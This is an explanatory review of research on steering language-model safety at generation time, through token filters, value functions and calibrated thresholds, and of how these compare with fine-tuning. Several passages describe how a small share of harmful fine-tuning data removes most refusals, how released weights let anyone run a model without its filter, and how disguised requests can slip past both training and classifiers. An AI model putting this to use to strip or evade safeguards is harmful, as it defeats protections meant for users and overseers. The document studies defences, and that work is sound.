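Even the smaller improvement may be slightly overstated. Miyaoka and Inoue don't specify whether they generated new unfiltered texts for the comparison or reused the ones they had used to select the openings. If they reused them, the low positiveness of those texts is partly a result of the selection, because a second unfiltered attempt from the same openings would sometimes have turned out positive by chance.

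Miyaoka and Inoue interpret the results as a trade-off between more positive text and weaker intervention, which the operator can adjust through γ. The jump to γ = 1 supports this, but the other settings are hard to tell apart. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04. Naturalness varies by only 0.051 across the entire table. The smallest gain in positiveness over unfiltered text is 0.108, so it is more likely to be real.

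Naturalness ratings are low even without a filter, possibly because the judge was instructed to look for a coherent sequence of ideas but was given fragments that begin with a few words of somebody's post and often break off mid-sentence. The rating also hardly changes between γ = 0.8 and γ = 1, even though the string of hashtags described earlier was generated at γ = 1. Either that sample was unusually bad, or the rating is too coarse to reflect the damage.

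### What the classifier adds to the running time

At every setting of γ below 1, filtering added between 0.021 and 0.027 seconds per token, an increase of 18% to 24%. At γ = 1, generation took almost five times as long as without a filter. Dividing the extra time by the number of candidates tested gives roughly a millisecond or less per test.

The percentage increase looks small partly because the baseline generated only about nine tokens per second. Einbinder and colleagues' system ran a model of similar size on faster hardware and generated about 70 per second. If each CBF-LLM test took as long on that system as in Miyaoka and Inoue's experiment, the filter would more than double the time per token. Faster hardware would also speed up the classifier, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

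The classifier also has to reread the whole text for every candidate. The texts in this experiment had at most 35 tokens, and each test would take longer in a response of several hundred.

### A limit on false interventions

Einbinder and colleagues ask what share of responses the filter changes even though they would have been safe without it. If the value function is exact, they can put an upper limit on this share before running the filter.

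Imagine that the baseline model writes a response alone while someone calculates V after every token. The filter would have intervened if V ever fell below the threshold c. For a prompt that gets a safe response with probability p, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

P(V ever falls below c, given a safe ending) ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

The proof has four steps:

1. Replace V with the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V. A value of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a value of 0.1 to odds of 9. V falls below c exactly when the odds rise above (1 − c)/c.
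2. Consider only the responses that will end safely. Among these, the average odds after the next token equal the odds now.
3. Apply Ville's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and stays level on average, the chance that it ever reaches L times its starting value is at most 1/L.
4. The odds start at (1 − p)/p and have to reach (1 − c)/c. Dividing the second by the first gives L, and 1/L is the limit.

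The earlier "You are clumsy" example illustrates the second step, which is the least obvious, with a positive ending in place of a safe one. V was 0.34, so the odds of a bad ending are 0.66/0.34, or 1.94. The odds fall to 0.43 after "but" and rise to 9 after "and". Among the remarks that end well, 82% continue with "but" and 18% with "and". The average of the new odds is 0.82 × 0.43 + 0.18 × 9, which equals 1.94 again when the figures are not rounded. The average stays the same because tokens that sharply raise the odds of a bad ending are rare in good responses.

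A martingale is a quantity that stays level on average, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding £10. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching £10 and come out ahead on average, so the game would not be fair.

Suppose every prompt has an 84% chance of a safe response, roughly the baseline figure on HH-RLHF. The odds of an unsafe ending then start at 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19. With c = 0.1, the odds must reach 9 before the filter intervenes, which is about 47 times the starting value, so the filter changes at most about 2% of safe responses. With c = 0.5, the odds only have to reach 1, and the limit rises to 19%. With c = 0.84, the limit is 100%, which gives the operator no information.

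Although prompts vary in risk, the overall limit depends only on the total share of safe responses. Einbinder and colleagues average (1 − p)/p over the prompts that led to safe responses, which weights each prompt in proportion to p. Multiplying (1 − p)/p by p gives 1 − p, so the average is the overall unsafe share divided by the overall safe share. The figures of 2% and 19% therefore still apply if 84% is only an average across prompts.

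However, false interventions may be spread very unevenly across prompts. With c = 0.5, the limit is 2% for a prompt that gets a safe response 98% of the time, and 43% for one that gets a safe response 70% of the time. A filter is probably much more likely to make an unnecessary change when a user asks a legitimate question about a risky subject than when someone asks for a recipe.

### Setting the threshold from examples

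The proof holds only if the value function is exact. With a learned estimate, the odds may not stay level on average, and the limit may fail. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method.

They generate responses to 1,000 held-out prompts with the baseline model and keep those that the judge model labels safe (79% to 86%, depending on the dataset). For each safe response, they record the lowest estimated value at any token. A filter with threshold c would have changed the response exactly when this minimum is below c. One pass through the responses therefore shows which ones a filter would have changed at any threshold.

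The operator chooses a, the highest acceptable rate of false interventions. With n safe responses, the method uses the highest threshold that leaves at most (n + 1)a − 1, rounded down, of their minimums below it. With 99 safe responses and a rate of 5%, at most four minimums can be below the threshold, so it is set at the fifth-lowest. If a new safe response is ranked with these 99 by minimum, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the probability that its minimum is below the threshold is at most 5%.

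The guarantee depends only on the ranking of scores, so it holds for any scorer. If a scorer often gives harmless passages low values, the minimums are low, which lowers the threshold and lets more unsafe text through. Poor scoring therefore reduces safety but doesn't raise false interventions above the permitted rate.

However, the guarantee holds only if the new prompts resemble the ones used for calibration. A threshold calibrated on general chat would carry no guarantee on a medical helpline. The rate is also an average over all users, so some groups may see far more false interventions than others.

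### Measured rates and running costs

In the tests, the rate of false interventions stayed close to the permitted rate at every setting. The table gives the share of all responses that the filter changed, and Mistral 7B's generation speed when the filter can draw up to 40 candidates per token.

| Permitted false interventions | Changed, HH-RLHF | Changed, PKU-SafeRLHF | Changed, BeaverTails | Tokens per second, HH-RLHF | Tokens per second, BeaverTails |
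|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 19% | 15% | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| 25% | 36% | 39% | 31% | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| 45% | 56% | 59% | 52% | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| 65% | 69% | 76% | 69% | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| 85% | 87% | 88% | 85% | 44.7 | 53.7 |

Combining the two rates gives an estimate of how many safe and unsafe responses the filter changed. On HH-RLHF, about 84 of every 100 baseline responses were safe. At the 5% setting, the filter should change about 4 of those, but it changed 17 responses in total, so the other 13 must come from the 16 unsafe ones, or roughly four out of five. Yet the judge rated only 83% of the output harmless, about the same as without a filter. With such a low threshold, the filter probably replaces a token or two, and the response then continues to a similar ending.

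At the 25% setting, about 21 of the 36 changed responses were already safe. The other 15 were nearly all of the unsafe ones, so raising the permitted rate further can't reach many more. Raising it to 45% does steer the unsafe responses more strongly, and the share of harmless output rises from 89.5% to 93.5%, but the filter also changes about 17 more safe responses in every 100.

Einbinder and colleagues report that the other steering methods they tested changed every response. This exaggerates the difference between those methods and value-filtered decoding. The paper's version of Controlled Decoding draws 40 tokens and picks one of them at random, so it would usually produce a different text even with the reweighting strength set to zero. Similarity in meaning is a fairer comparison, and as described earlier, value-filtered decoding did best on that too.

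A false intervention can turn a safe response into an unsafe one. In three of the six examples that Einbinder and colleagues print, the baseline response was safe and the filtered one was not. In one, a user asked how to isolate people through emotional manipulation. The baseline response went on to describe the damage that manipulation causes, while the filtered response opened with a promise to help readers recognise and prevent it, then listed the tactics. Einbinder and colleagues chose these examples partly to show where the method needs work, so the examples don't show how common such cases are.

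The share of responses that the judge rated helpful fell from 50% at the 5% setting to 42% at the 85% setting on HH-RLHF, and from 57% to 47% on BeaverTails. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Some of this decline is intended, because the judge was instructed to count a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if that was to help with a crime, and as unhelpful if it refused or offered a legal alternative. Among safe responses, Einbinder and colleagues found no significant loss of helpfulness, whereas the other steering methods did reduce it.

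Generation on HH-RLHF was 35% slower at the 85% setting than at the 5% setting. It slows as more tokens are rejected because the program first draws one token, and draws the other 39 only if that one fails. Testing a token requires the hidden state for the extended text, which the model would have to compute anyway to predict the following token, so a token that passes adds very little work. If the token is rejected, that computation is wasted.

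Drawing fewer candidates saves some time. At the 85% setting on HH-RLHF, the program generated 48.8 tokens per second with up to 10 candidates and 40.0 with up to 80. The number of candidates had no discernible effect on harmlessness or helpfulness, so an operator could probably use 10. Einbinder and colleagues also wrote a version for vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. This version was faster overall and ran at similar speeds at the 5% and 85% settings, but it also slowed down as the number of candidates grew.

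### Whether a few early tokens decide safety

If a few early tokens determine whether a response is safe, a filter could check those closely and leave the rest alone. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which compared models before and after safety training and found that the KL divergence between them is mostly in the first few tokens of the response. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a simple refusal made it about as safe as a safety-trained one.

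*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests why safety training mainly changes the opening tokens of a response. Once a response has begun "I cannot help with", even the model without that training will usually complete the refusal, so the later tokens need little correction.

*First Token Matters* (2026) found that position also matters in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method trains the internal representation of one artificial token and inserts that token at the start of the response. Adding it to an existing safety method reduced the harm measure on the StrongReject benchmark from 6.4 to 2.6. The same kind of token worked much less well when trained to go before the user's prompt.

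*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 7B before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trained model answered harmful questions, and both versions then predicted each next token of those answers. The researchers defined "safety tokens" as the 50 tokens whose average probability rose most with training. The top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

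They then changed the raw scores of these 50 tokens in the untrained version and tested it on harmful prompts. As a control, they did the same with random tokens.

| Change to the 50 tokens | Harmful answers, safety tokens | Harmful answers, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to each raw score | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Ban them | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Adding 5 to a token's raw score multiplies its odds against the unaltered tokens by about 148, so the model could hardly avoid phrases such as "I cannot". The test didn't include harmless prompts, and the altered model might well have refused those too. Banning the tokens had a much smaller effect, so the model can often decline in other words. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety relies on a limited set of tokens, but their results show only that boosting these tokens is enough to produce refusals, not that refusals depend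 on them. They also banned the tokens only in the untrained version, which already gives those tokens less probability.

A list like this wouldn't work as a filter, because most of its words are equally common in harmful answers. The top ten also doesn't include "advice", the word where the two replies to the would-be jewel thief diverged.

Other measurements show a weaker concentration. *EOPSA* (2026) examined the tokens on which a model in training differed from the safer teacher it was learning from. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of these but accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence. On average, a safety-critical token contributed about 2.3 times as much as one of the other tokens, but more than half the divergence came from other differences, such as style.

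Whether changes concentrate early in a response also depends on the method. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses the conversation and then writes a token that records its decision. Safety training changed the probabilities mostly during the assessment and around that decision, and hardly at all afterwards. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports high divergence throughout the model's responses to safety questions, with little change on general ones. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) adjusts a response during generation without retraining the model. At the first position, "However" gained the most probability, but the method also changed tokens in the middle and at the end.

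Value-filtered decoding also often acts after the first few tokens. In five of Einbinder and colleagues' six printed examples, the filtered and unfiltered responses share an opening that ranges from 8 words to more than 30. Mistral typically began these responses with a disclaimer about illegal or harmful behaviour, and they diverged only after it. A filter that checked only the first five tokens would have missed all five points of divergence.

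## How filtering compares with fine-tuning

Filtering changes which tokens a model picks during generation, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In theory the two can produce the same behaviour, because most preference training targets a distribution that an ideal reweighting filter would also produce. In practice, neither produces that distribution exactly. The two methods also differ in cost, in the access they need and in how easily someone can undo them.

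### The distribution both methods aim for

Developers who train on human preferences want responses with high rewards, but they don't want the model to drift too far from where it started. They therefore look for the distribution Q over complete responses that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ Q(y)r(y) − β D(Q‖P)

Here y is a complete response, r(y) is its reward, P is the baseline model's distribution, and β sets the penalty for moving away from P. This is the same problem that exponential reweighting solves for single tokens, with whole responses in place of tokens and 1/β in place of λ. The same steps give

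Q(y) = P(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / W

where W makes the probabilities sum to 1. Chittepu and colleagues prove this for a reward that already includes a penalty for harm. RLHF moves the weights towards this distribution, and direct preference optimization (DPO) derives its training rule from the formula.

A filter has to produce Q one token at a time. To find the right probability for a token t, add up Q over every complete response that begins with the text so far followed by t, then divide by the total for the text so far. The result is

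Q[t] = P[t] · exp(u(x ⊕ t) − u(x))

where u(x) is the logarithm of the average of exp(r(y)/β) over all the ways the baseline model might finish x. This is exponential reweighting with u as the score. A filter that knew u exactly would generate every response as often as a perfectly fine-tuned model.

The model that answers customer complaints opens with "Sorry" or "Look" equally often, and its replies are polite 90% of the time after "Sorry" and 10% of the time after "Look". If a polite reply has a reward of 1, a rude one has a reward of 0, and β = 0.5, the average of exp(r/β) is 6.75 after "Sorry" and 1.64 after "Look". The ideal filter and the ideal fine-tuned model therefore both open with "Sorry" 80% of the time, and 88% of their replies are polite, compared with 50% for the baseline model.

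Controlled Decoding uses a simpler score, the average reward, and then exponentiates it. In this example it opens with "Sorry" 83% of the time, which is close to the ideal share. With β = 0.1, however, it does so 99.97% of the time, when the ideal share is 90%. It almost never uses the other opening, which a perfectly trained model would use in a tenth of its replies, nearly all of them polite. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective behind RLHF and DPO.

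The equivalence doesn't extend to filters that reject tokens. A threshold or barrier rule treats all the tokens it accepts the same way, whatever their rewards, so it generally produces a distribution other than Q.

### Why the results differ in practice

Token-level methods can only approximate u, because it is an average over every possible continuation. Fine-tuning avoids part of this difficulty because it can train the model using only rewards for finished responses. With a filter, an error in the score for a fragment directly changes the next token.

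Fine-tuning has its own source of error. Developers have limited prompts and computing time, so training may stop well short of Q. It may also work on the training prompts but work poorly on others. Neither approach can correct a reward model that prefers the wrong responses. Mudgal and colleagues concentrate on KL divergences below 10 because models that move further show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

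Fine-tuning is better suited than filtering to large changes in a model's behaviour. Suppose that only one in a million of the baseline model's responses meets the goal. A token filter with a good value function could steer towards those responses, but developers would have to train that function on almost no successful examples. They can instead write several thousand good responses and train the model to imitate them. After fine-tuning, generating each token takes the same amount of compute however large the change was.

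A filter that rejects "Look" doesn't change the model's tendency to write it, so the filter has to act again in the next reply. Fine-tuning can change the tendency itself, so that a well-trained model starts with "Sorry" without a scorer. This is what people mean when they say that fine-tuning can change what a model plans to say. A filter with an ideal value function would produce the same text, but the filters people can build often detect the problem only after the model has begun a bad answer.

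### Direct comparisons

In *Controlled Decoding*, Mudgal and colleagues compared reweighting with three fine-tuning methods: PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF; DPO; and IPO, a relative of DPO. To make the comparison fairer, they used "online" versions of DPO and IPO, so that all the methods learned from the same rewards. In these versions, the model being trained writes two responses and the reward model determines which one to prefer.

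The experiments varied the strength of each method and plotted reward against KL divergence over the whole response. This measure favours PPO, DPO and IPO because they directly optimise the trade-off between the two, while token-level reweighting optimises each step separately. Even so, reweighting beat fine-tuning when the goal was longer replies, though not when it was helpfulness and harmlessness.

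Length is unusually easy to score. The reward was the logarithm of the number of tokens divided by 1,024, so it contained no errors of human judgement. Both results fit the theory, since reweighting should match a well-trained model only if the scores it uses are good.

Mudgal and colleagues placed selection between blocks of text on the same plot by using an upper limit on its divergence. Choosing the best of K samples gives a divergence of at most ln K − (K − 1)/K, which is 0.64 for K = 4, so a 128-token response made of four 32-token blocks has a divergence of at most 2.55. The true divergence may be lower, so the plots may understate how well this method does.

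The 2026 comparison by Chittepu and colleagues, described earlier, is more relevant to safety and less favourable to token-level methods. Their baseline was Llama 3.2 3B after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions. They compared it with methods that steered the model during generation and with two that trained it further, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO (a version of DPO that uses safety labels).

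| Method | Does it change the weights? | Result according to the reward and cost models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Yes | Best balance of all the methods |
| Best of 20 complete responses, with calibrated harm penalty | No | More helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness |
| ARGS, its partial-response variant and CD-Q | No | Less harmful than the baseline, but also less helpful |

GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first and rated the best-of-20 responses about the same as SafeDPO's. This second evaluation matters because the evaluation models come from the group behind Safe RLHF, which could have given that method an advantage.

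The best-of-20 result gives some support for leaving the model's weights unchanged, but it doesn't show how well token filters work, because the model writes 20 complete responses and returns one. Chittepu and colleagues also had to write their own version of SafeDPO, so its ranking could change with better tuning.

None of these experiments included a barrier filter. Miyaoka and Inoue compare CBF-LLM with unfiltered generation and blockwise best-of-K, but not with any fine-tuned model. Einbinder and colleagues compare value-filtered decoding only with other ways of generating text from the same weights. So there is no direct evidence on whether either rejection filter would do better than fine-tuning on the same examples.

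### Who pays, and when

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once, while a filter adds compute to every response. Suppose that preference training takes 200 GPU-hours, and that a filter takes 50 GPU-hours to train its scorer and adds 20% to the compute used for generation. The filter uses less compute overall until the service has spent 750 GPU-hours generating text. A small research project might never reach that point, but a popular chatbot would soon pass it. With best-of-20 sampling, which adds 1,900%, the filter would lose its advantage after about eight GPU-hours.

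These figures are invented, because published comparisons rarely give the totals. Chittepu and colleagues list their hardware but not their training times. They used four A100 GPUs for Safe RLHF, two for SafeDPO, and two for the reward and cost models and the scorers that the token-level methods needed. Safe RLHF also needs a reward model and a cost model, so a filter built from them avoids only the final stage of training.

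Better design can reduce the computation needed per token. Chittepu and colleagues' version of CD-Q predicts the value of every possible next token in one pass, which made it faster than ARGS. Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing between blocks could match the reward of choosing between complete responses while using up to ten times fewer samples. Choosing between blocks also shortens the wait, because the user can see the first block before the model has written the rest.

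A filter makes more sense than fine-tuning for occasional or changing goals. If a company wants a special tone for a two-week campaign, it may generate too little text to justify fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning will probably cost less if the company wants every response to be polite for years.

### Access, and who can remove the protection

CBF-LLM doesn't need access to the baseline model's weights, but it needs control over which token comes next. A customer who receives only finished text from a commercial model can't insert such a filter. The same customer may be able to fine-tune the model, because many providers offer fine-tuning as a service, as Wang and colleagues note. The provider changes the weights without handing them over.

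If a company runs the model on its own servers, users can't switch off the filter. But if the company releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter, because the filter is a separate program. They don't need any training data or technical attack.

Fine-tuning stores safety behavior in the weights, so copies of the model keep it. This makes fine-tuning more useful than filtering for protecting a model that the developer intends to release, but the protection isn't permanent. Anyone who has the weights can train the model again, and the experiments below show that a small share of harmful examples can remove most of its tendency to refuse.

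Neither method is secure against a determined person with full access to the model. Fine-tuning still protects the many people who download a model and use it unchanged, but a filter protects them only if they install it.

### Changing a goal or undoing a mistake

Miyaoka and Inoue base their argument for a filter over fine-tuning on two imagined scenarios. In one, a company discovers a serious ethical problem with the data it used for alignment. If it fine-tuned the model on that data, removing the data's influence is difficult, and the company may have to suspend the service. With CBF-LLM, it could disable the filter, correct the scoring function and keep the service running.

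However, disabling the filter also removes its protection. Users may not mind a few days without a filter meant to make text cheerful, but if the filter was meant to prevent dangerous instructions, the company might have to suspend the service anyway.

A company can reverse fine-tuning by keeping a copy of the earlier weights and returning to it. Many developers use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged, so they can remove the additions later. But a company can't easily remove one bad influence while keeping everything else the model learned in the same round of training.

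The filter's advantage is therefore that the company can repair it faster. Retraining a small classifier takes less time than repeating preference training on a large model, and the company can test the classifier on stored text before switching it on. Finding and replacing the bad examples may take just as long in either case.

In the other scenario, the operator adds a readability filter to a model that already writes positive text, without changing the first filter or retraining the model. Mudgal and colleagues do something similar with reweighting, combining scorers for different goals during generation. With fine-tuning, the operator would usually retrain the model and would have to check that it still met the original goal.

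This is a stronger argument, but Miyaoka and Inoue didn't test it, and two filters together can leave very few acceptable tokens. Further training could teach the model to write simple, cheerful sentences directly, so the two goals might conflict less. Adding the filter is quicker than further training, but it may not give better text.

Einbinder and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning reduced a model's general capabilities or made it forget previous alignment. A filter can also make answers less helpful, but only while it is on, because switching it off restores the original model.

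### How later fine-tuning weakens trained safety

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model for a particular job. Wang and colleagues tested what happens if some of the fine-tuning data is harmful. The jobs were solving school maths problems, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and sorting news stories by topic, and for each they used 4,500 ordinary examples and 500 harmful ones.

They then measured how often the model answered harmful requests from HarmBench. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B, in percentages. PACT is the remedy Wang and colleagues propose.

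| Job | Harmful answers before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PACT | Job accuracy before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 7.0 | 94.5 | 29.5 | 56.6 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| Sentiment | 7.0 | 95.0 | 20.5 | 87.2 | 95.9 | 92.8 |
| News topics | 7.0 | 95.0 | 13.5 | 83.2 | 89.9 | 89.1 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model almost stopped refusing harmful requests, though nine out of ten training examples had nothing to do with harm. Its accuracy improved on every task, so a company that tested only task accuracy would have missed the problem.

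Wang and colleagues also write, citing earlier research, that fine-tuning on harmless data alone can weaken refusals. In their own test with no harmful data, however, the rate of harmful answers on the news task rose only from 7% to 8%, and results on two other safety tests improved slightly. Fine-tuning on other harmless data may still make a model less safe, but this experiment suggests that it doesn't always happen.

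PACT tries to preserve the probabilities of the 50 "safety tokens" described earlier, such as "I" and "cannot", while leaving the rest of the vocabulary free to change. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the program gives each of the 50 tokens a weight. The weight is larger if the original safety training raised the token's probability more.
2. During training, a frozen copy of the safety-trained model reads each example. The training loss adds a penalty if the new model's probabilities for the safety tokens move away from those of the frozen copy.
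3. The frozen copy also reads the answer without the user's request, and the program blends the predictions from the two readings.
4. The program uses the blend at full strength near the start of the answer and gradually reduces the share from the reading without the request.

The third step is necessary because the frozen copy can be a poor guide on harmful examples. If the example answer has started to explain something dangerous, even a safety-trained model may predict that the explanation will continue. The harmful context has less effect on the model's prediction when the request is left out. Under the paper's formula, the prediction made without the request always makes up between 27% and 73% of the blend at the start of an answer.

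Adding the reading without the request made the biggest difference when Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the news task. A penalty over the whole vocabulary left the rate of harmful answers at 73%. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens reduced the rate to 69%, weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5%, and adding the reading without the request reduced it to 10.5%. The final step raised it slightly to 13.5% but improved accuracy on the task. The size of each effect may depend on the order, but the results don't support attributing most of the reduction to the small number of tokens.

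PACT also worked on other models trained on the maths task. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of harmful answers was 87% after ordinary fine-tuning and zero after PACT. For Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 86% and 14.5%. Earlier defences were less consistent. One of them, AsFT, kept the rate at 7% on Llama 3.2 1B but left it at 95% on Llama 3.1 8B.

Wang and colleagues say PACT brings Qwen close to its initial level of safety, but that is generous on HarmBench, where the rate after PACT was still about two to four times the initial 7%. PACT also works only if the person running the training chooses to use it. A provider can build it into a fine-tuning service, but someone with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

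This kind of training would leave a filter outside the model intact, but the filter might work less well afterwards. A classifier that reads text would give the same words the same scores, but a value function that reads hidden states would probably need retraining, as it would for any new baseline model. Even with an exact value function, few tokens would be acceptable if the model now answered 95% of harmful requests. An operator who relies on a filter should therefore retest it whenever the model changes.

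### Why operators combine the two

If training has already made most responses safe, a filter rejects fewer tokens, so generation is faster. Its rate of false interventions can also be lower. At a threshold of 0.5, the limit on false interventions described earlier is about 5% if the baseline model is safe 95% of the time, but 100% if it is safe only half the time.

Einbinder and colleagues' experiments combine the two methods, since their Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B models had already been trained to follow instructions. In the test without added noise, the filter removed 59% of the remaining unsafe responses on HH-RLHF, 73% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 46% on BeaverTails. However, the settings allowed it to change between 45% and 85% of the safe responses, a serious drawback for a service whose users mostly ask harmless questions.

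Large services can reduce that drawback by stopping only a few responses. Anthropic's streaming classifiers, for example, guard models that the company has also trained to refuse harmful requests. The training handles most requests without extra computation per token, and the classifiers catch some of the failures. If training fails on 5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses a fifth of those, 1% get through. The real figure could be much higher if the same disguised requests fool both.

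Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, provide further evidence that an added safety layer works better on a well-trained model. Their method adjusts the user's prompt instead of filtering tokens, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. It makes tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, generates several responses, and uses OpenAI's moderation service to score them for harm. It then adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers the score, repeating until the score is below 0.1 or ten rounds have passed.

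The table shows how many of 2,000 disguised harmful requests led to responses that the service flagged as harmful.

| Model | Flagged without the method | Flagged with the method | Average optimisation time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 12.1 seconds |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 28.3 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 12.2 seconds |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 | 0 | 12.4 seconds |
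| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 21.1 seconds |

The same moderation service guided the search and scored the results, so the zeros show only that the responses passed the service's check, and some may still have been harmful. On 210 harmless but unusual prompts, the average harm score didn't rise for any model. Saglam and Kalogerias take this as a sign that the method leaves good answers intact, but a harm score doesn't measure whether an answer became less useful.

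Gemma 3 1B was the exception, and the researchers suggest that its safety training may be too weak for small changes to produce a safe response. Its smaller internal representation of each token may also be a reason. They conclude that the method amplifies existing safety training and can't fully replace it. A reversed search for harmful responses failed, which they also attribute to the models' training.

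Adding a second defence to a safety-trained model doesn't always help. With safety training alone, Llama 3.1 8B gave 17 responses to the 400 HarmBench requests that the moderation service flagged. The service flagged 22 with AdaSteer, which adjusts hidden states, and 25 with RESTA, which adds random noise to the prompt's representation. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither method reduced the number of flagged responses.

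### Models that reason before they answer

Most of the filter experiments described so far used models with nine billion parameters or fewer. Saglam and Kalogerias tested two larger models that can write out their reasoning before answering, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 14B, but they didn't test a token filter. They also generated only 128 tokens per response. A reasoning model can use that many before it reaches its answer, so their results are weak evidence about the safety of complete answers.

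Reasoning creates a problem for filters that score the text so far. A model may describe what makes a question about poisons dangerous before deciding whether to refuse it. A toxicity or harm classifier could reject those words and disrupt the reasoning that would have led to a refusal. The operator could filter only the final answer, but by then the model may have worked out a detailed harmful plan in its reasoning.

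In principle, a value function is better suited to filtering a model that reasons before it answers, because it can learn that an alarming sentence in the reasoning often comes before a safe answer. But training it would require many complete responses, each perhaps thousands of tokens long. Fine-tuning can change the reasoning directly, by rewarding the model when it identifies a harmful request and declines, and it doesn't require a scorer to run on every token during generation.
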